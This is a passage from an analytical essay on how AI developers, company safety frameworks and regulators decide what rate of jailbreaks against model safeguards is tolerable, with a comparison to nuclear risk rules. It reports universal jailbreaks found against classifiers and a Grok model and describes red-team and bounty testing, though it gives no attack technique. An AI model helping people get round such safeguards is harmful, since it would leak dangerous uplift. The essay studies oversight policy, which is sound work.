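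On the discoverability axis, a jailbreak scores lower while the person who reported it keeps it quiet, so publication makes it more severe by definition. This is a fair description of immediate risk, but it assumes that no hostile group has found the technique independently. It also gives developers another argument for the confidentiality agreements that researchers already complain about.

Adding the scores can also give the same total to a public, easy technique that helps slightly and a secret, hard-to-use one that gives expert-level help. Anthropic addresses this by allowing discretion to raise a level. The Frontier Model Forum's November framework addresses it more firmly by capping the other scores, so a jailbreak that adds little can't be rated higher just because it is popular.

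The forum's framework also puts uplift first. It is the closest thing to wider adoption of Anthropic's approach, but it is only a first version, and Anthropic was still calling its own scale an early draft in November. Both cover only cyberattacks, so a developer that wants to argue that a leaked answer about a pathogen provides little uplift has no shared scale for rating that answer.

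## Who decides what rate is tolerable

The draft severity scales grade individual jailbreaks, but they don't set limits on how many a developer may leave open or how much leakage is acceptable. Each developer decides this itself in a published document, usually called a frontier safety framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits Anthropic with the first framework and counts 11 other companies that have followed. Among the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, only xAI's has included a numerical ceiling on how often safeguards may fail.

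### The company frameworks

In August 2025 xAI (now SpaceXAI) began requiring that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries (requests it is supposed to refuse) before being deployed. How strict this limit is depends on which queries the company sends and how hard it tries to disguise them. FAR.AI later found that most of its expert's combinations of known tricks were universal jailbreaks for the company's Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. FAR.AI used its own requests, so this doesn't show that the company broke its rule, but it does show that a model could meet a 5% limit on one set of prompts and far exceed it on another.

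Anthropic's 2025 classifiers would have stayed within the same limit, since they let through 4.4% of attacks. In the public demo that followed, someone found a universal jailbreak after a week.

The other four developers state their limits in words.

| Developer and date of framework | Standard for releasing a dangerous model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A strong argument that users "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe | The best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons |
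| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Tools available in 2021, for known biological and chemical weapons |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An internal body finds the safety case adequate | Harm beyond what would happen without the model, with no year fixed |
| Meta, February 2025 | Mitigations remove any significant uplift towards a catastrophe | Existing tools and resources, with no year fixed |
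| xAI, August 2025 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | None needed for this ceiling |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI doesn't specify how probable such harm may become before the risk is no longer "sufficiently" small. Two careful employees could therefore apply the standard correctly to the same bounty results and still disagree about releasing the model.

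Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to a standard for jailbreaks. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, it asks a developer to show that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt. It also promises classifiers at least as robust as its "initial Constitutional Classifiers". That promise could work like a maximum jailbreak rate if it were clear which system and test it referred to, but Anthropic's early versions performed quite differently. The prototype withstood its bug bounty, while the less restrictive demo version was jailbroken.

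The policy is less firm about the attackers who now worry Anthropic most. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, it recommends that the whole industry make reliable jailbreaks unlikely even for well-funded teams. Anthropic's own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting the threats. Here it doesn't repeat that it expects to meet the recommended standard. Anthropic has so far judged its models to be below this threshold, so the difference between its plan and the recommendation hasn't yet mattered.

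OpenAI and Anthropic each use a fixed baseline year to decide when a model needs strong safeguards. OpenAI's choice of 2021 is more cautious because it predates ChatGPT and so counts nearly all the help that chatbots give. Neither company uses its baseline year to decide how well the safeguards must work, and both allow themselves to consider what rivals are doing when they make that decision.

#### Sign-off

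At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind and Meta also leave the decision to internal councils or senior managers.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the company's scaling policy, make the final decision on each risk report. They then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. If a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. This safeguard is unusual because it gives the marginal-uplift case extra scrutiny.

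The extra scrutiny is narrower than it seems. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks look lower given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. This excludes the argument that a leaked answer adds little to textbooks and search engines. The approval also applies to risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and not to every launch or jailbreak dispute. Anthropic must analyse its competitors and the benefits of going ahead only if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high. In February 2026 it judged that risk "very low but not negligible" for known chemical and biological weapons, so it did not have to do the extra analysis for them.

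#### What outsiders can check

Anthropic publishes its risk reports with some passages removed and discloses the removals. It must obtain an outside review only when a report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. The rules for a full review are good because reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, see nearly everything, and can publish their disagreements. The company also commissions a yearly third-party check, but only of whether it followed its own procedures.

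METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has examined one of these reports. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

Developers run other checks themselves. Anthropic set a goal of having an internal way to find jailbreaks that was at least as good as all its bounty participants together. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced that the company had met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. If the comparison holds up, this is a real advance, because the company could test every new classifier without waiting for volunteers. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, just as developers grade the jailbreaks that bounty hunters send them.

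Outsiders can check less at OpenAI, which hasn't published results from its biology bounties. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety framework because of what its newest models could do. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a model at its highest risk level, Critical, until it had specified safeguards for that level.

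### Clauses about what rivals release

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

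Anthropic rewrote its policy along similar lines in February 2026. The original RSP committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out three situations in which rivals' conduct changes Anthropic's duties:

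- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and will delay until it can.
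- If a rival adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic does not promise a delay in the most likely situation, where it has no clear lead and some competitors are careless, though its policy says it would "strongly consider" one.

"Highly capable" here refers only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so the first two promises don't apply to ordinary disputes about jailbreaks, though they may matter soon. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. Critics were attacking the company at the time for racing towards AI that can build itself, which suggests that the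 part concerned automated research.

#### The case for the clauses

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. The public faces the combined risk from all models, and if careful developers stop while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developers would also lose the means to do safety research and the standing to influence policy. In the earlier example of the rising baseline, withholding one model would have prevented hardly any successful attacks.

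Candour also has some value, because a company under pressure may weaken its safeguards whatever it has promised, and OpenAI at least has to announce that it is doing so. The third of Anthropic's situations raises standards by the same logic as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, under which a developer is at fault for lacking defences that others already use.

#### The case against

The clause drew criticism from the start, and Fortune (2025) reported that it was among the main objections to OpenAI's revised framework. The simplest objection is that a safety limit constrains little if it loosens when someone else behaves badly. In a list of complaints about Anthropic that thezvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin criticizes the new RSP for abandoning the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop.

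The clauses can also trigger one another. If one company relaxes its safeguards because of a careless rival, a third company can cite both to justify relaxing its own. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival doesn't prevent this, because the worst competitor's safeguards then set the minimum.

Its condition about overall risk is a better constraint, but it depends on how far the two companies' weaknesses overlap, which companies don't publish. The earlier invented figures had 200 attempts a year and equally capable models that raise the success rate from 1% to 3%. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop half of all attackers and OpenAI's stop 90%. If OpenAI relaxes to 51%, it is still the more protective of the two. If the same jailbreaks work on both models, everyone who can get into OpenAI's model could already get into the rival's, so the change adds no successful attacks.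 If the weaknesses are unrelated, the share of attackers who can get into at least one model rises from 55% to about 75%, which adds roughly 0.8 successful attacks a year. To measure the overlap, the companies would have to share their jailbreaks, which their confidentiality agreements make harder.

Anthropic's own conduct is also evidence against its premise that a developer can't be the first to slow down. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to* (Mathur) reports that in November 2026 the company postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to strengthen safety and security, though no incident had forced it to. Six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American companies are often only months apart. But it is far short of the open-ended pause that Anthropic's old policy promised, and the reasons had more to do with model theft and alignment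 than with jailbreaks.

On balance, the clauses are easier to defend as a forecast of what companies will do than as a standard for what they should do. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it writes in the RSP that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

### What public authorities require

The EU comes closest to making developers say how much risk they will accept. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes one way to meet them. A company that signs the safety chapter must define its own criteria for accepting each systemic risk, normally as measurable tiers of model capability, and explain why meeting them makes the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for error in its tests and must not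 go ahead if the criteria aren't met. Its safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaking, but the code doesn't set a tolerable success rate for those attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also relies on the companies' own documents. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds and safeguards, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. If the developer makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version with its reasons. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but it sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be.

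The definition in the Californian Act excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A company can therefore discount an answer that anyone could find in a library, but not one just because a rival's chatbot would also give it. Legislators have in effect chosen the internet without AI as the baseline for marginal uplift, as most uplift trials do. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 in June 2026 would not, by itself, have met that exclusion.

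New York's RAISE Act follows a similar pattern and takes effect in January 2027. Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 bring in outside auditors. If they audit against the company's own framework, they can establish whether the company did what it said, but the company still decides what jailbreak rate is tolerable. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian, New York and EU rules. Those frameworks were the best material available, but they lacked numbers, and so do the rules based on them.

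Companies can also keep their legal documents separate from their internal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under the Californian and EU rules, while the company describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. Calvin says in his list that Anthropic's equivalent legal document contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Separate documents make it easier to tell what the law requires, but they also mean a company can break a promise in its main framework without necessarily breaking the law.

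Federal requirements are looser still. The Commerce Department's testing agency, CAISI, examines models before and after release, and the June 2026 directive against Fable 5 showed that the government can act on what it learns. But officials did not name an acceptable level of leakage when they imposed or lifted the order. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the signatories agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and lets the companies decide how much risk is tolerable.

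### How nuclear regulators limit added risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes numerical guidelines on a similar question. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, covers requests by operators to change a plant's operating terms in ways that may add some risk, such as keeping a backup pump out of service for longer repairs. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year.

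| Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor per year | How the NRC normally treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, usually without needing the plant's total |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times stricter, covers accidents that would release a lot of radioactive material early. Besides meeting these limits, the operator must keep several independent layers of defence and adequate safety margins, and monitor what happens after the change. The NRC also considers the cumulative effect of earlier changes, so that an operator can't get a large increase in risk approved in small steps.

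The important feature for AI is that the permitted increase in risk shrinks as the total rises. An operator can request a change that adds 4 in 1,000,000 if the plant's total is 5 in 100,000, but normally not if it is 2 in 10,000. The marginal-uplift case works the other way round, because a developer's contribution looks smaller as other models make attacks easier.

A hypothetical rule for AI shows the difference. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add up to 0.5 successful attacks a year while the total stayed below three, but only 0.05 once the total rose above that. The model in the earlier example, which added 0.4 to a total of 2.4, would pass. After rivals released models that were easy to misuse, the same model added only 0.1 to a total of 5.1, and it would fail. Its developer could reasonably complain that it was being penalized for its rivals' carelessness. The NRC avoids this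 problem because the total belongs to one plant, which one operator controls.

The NRC also ties its numbers to a fixed baseline. Under safety goals it adopted in 1986, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for people living nearby should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Because the comparison is with the ordinary dangers of life, an operator gains nothing by showing that another company's reactor is worse.

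#### Why the numbers are possible

Nobody works out core damage frequency by counting meltdowns. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, then multiply the frequency of each by the chance that every system meant to stop it fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, that its backup generators all fail to start once in 1,000 times, and that the last line of cooling then fails once in ten:

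0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 5 in 1,000,000 per year

If longer repairs raise the generators' failure rate to 1.4 in 1,000, the result is 7 in 1,000,000. That increase of 2 in 1,000,000 falls in the middle band, so the answer depends on the plant's total.

The inputs to nuclear risk models come from decades of records on pumps, valves and generators at many similar plants. Engineers build the models to agreed standards, and reviewers from outside the plant check them. A similar calculation for AI is prevented by a lack of comparable data. Developers have some data on how often classifiers fail under attack, but almost none on how many people attempt an attack or what share of them succeed. The rarity of catastrophes can't be the obstacle, because they are rare in nuclear power too.

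The nuclear industry also took a long time to get here. The first big American study of this kind appeared in 1975. Reviewers found that it had understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later, and Regulatory Guide 1.174 came out almost 20 years after that. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives another reason for caution. It treats safety cases as a goal and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

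#### Sabotage

A person with a jailbreak looks for the moment when using it would do the most damage, whereas a generator failure isn't timed to cause harm. The probabilities in the table cover equipment failures, human mistakes and natural hazards, but not sabotage. The closest thing in nuclear power to a jailbreak is a deliberate attack on the plant, and the NRC sets no permitted frequency for that.

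The NRC instead uses a rule called the design basis threat to specify the kind of force that a plant must be able to repel, and it keeps the details secret. At least once every three years, a mock attacking force tries to get in while inspectors watch. If the guards lose, the operator has to fix the weakness.

This is probably the better model for jailbreaks. A regulator could name the attacker that safeguards must stop, such as the novice with $30,000 and six months in the example safety case, or a skilled team with much more. It could then pay people to try to break the safeguards with that budget. The limit would be a public decision, and no one would need to estimate how many attackers there are. The UK AI Security Institute already tests safeguards by attacking them, but it has no power to fail a developer. The standard would still need regular revision as attackers' tools improved,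 and it would largely leave out people who wait for someone else's jailbreak to appear online.

### Proposals for outside thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, compared thresholds for risk with thresholds for capability. One example of a risk threshold is a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. They found risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advised companies to set them, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also argued that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds.

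That division of labour still seems sensible, but the companies have mostly kept the capability thresholds and skipped setting the risk thresholds that were meant to justify them. Without risk thresholds, there is no standard for showing that a company has misjudged what counts as "significantly help" or "sufficiently minimize".

The two leading American companies both called for outside rules in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. Mathur reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and that regulators could block releases whose risks they found unacceptable. This would move the decision out of the company before release, which no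 rule now in force does, but it would not settle what "unacceptable" means. Amodei writes that risks can never be zero but that the right choices can make them "very small", which is similar to the language in the company frameworks.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, offers a starting point for shared safety standards. It is mainly about how capable a superintelligence should become relative to people, so it is only indirectly relevant to how often a chatbot's safeguards should be allowed to fail.

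Anthropic's lobbying has made some critics doubt how much power it wants a regulator to have. In October a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress leaked. thezvi judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin complained that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block an AI system. Amodei replied to him at length, and the essay he published the following month would, as Mathur describes it, give regulators an explicit power to block. The effect of a rule on residual jailbreaks would depend heavily on what must be proved to block a release, and by whom. If officials must prove that a jailbreak will cause a catastrophe before they can act, the developer's own estimate of uplift will usually stand, whereas if the developer must show that its safeguards meet a published test, missing evidence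 counts against the release.
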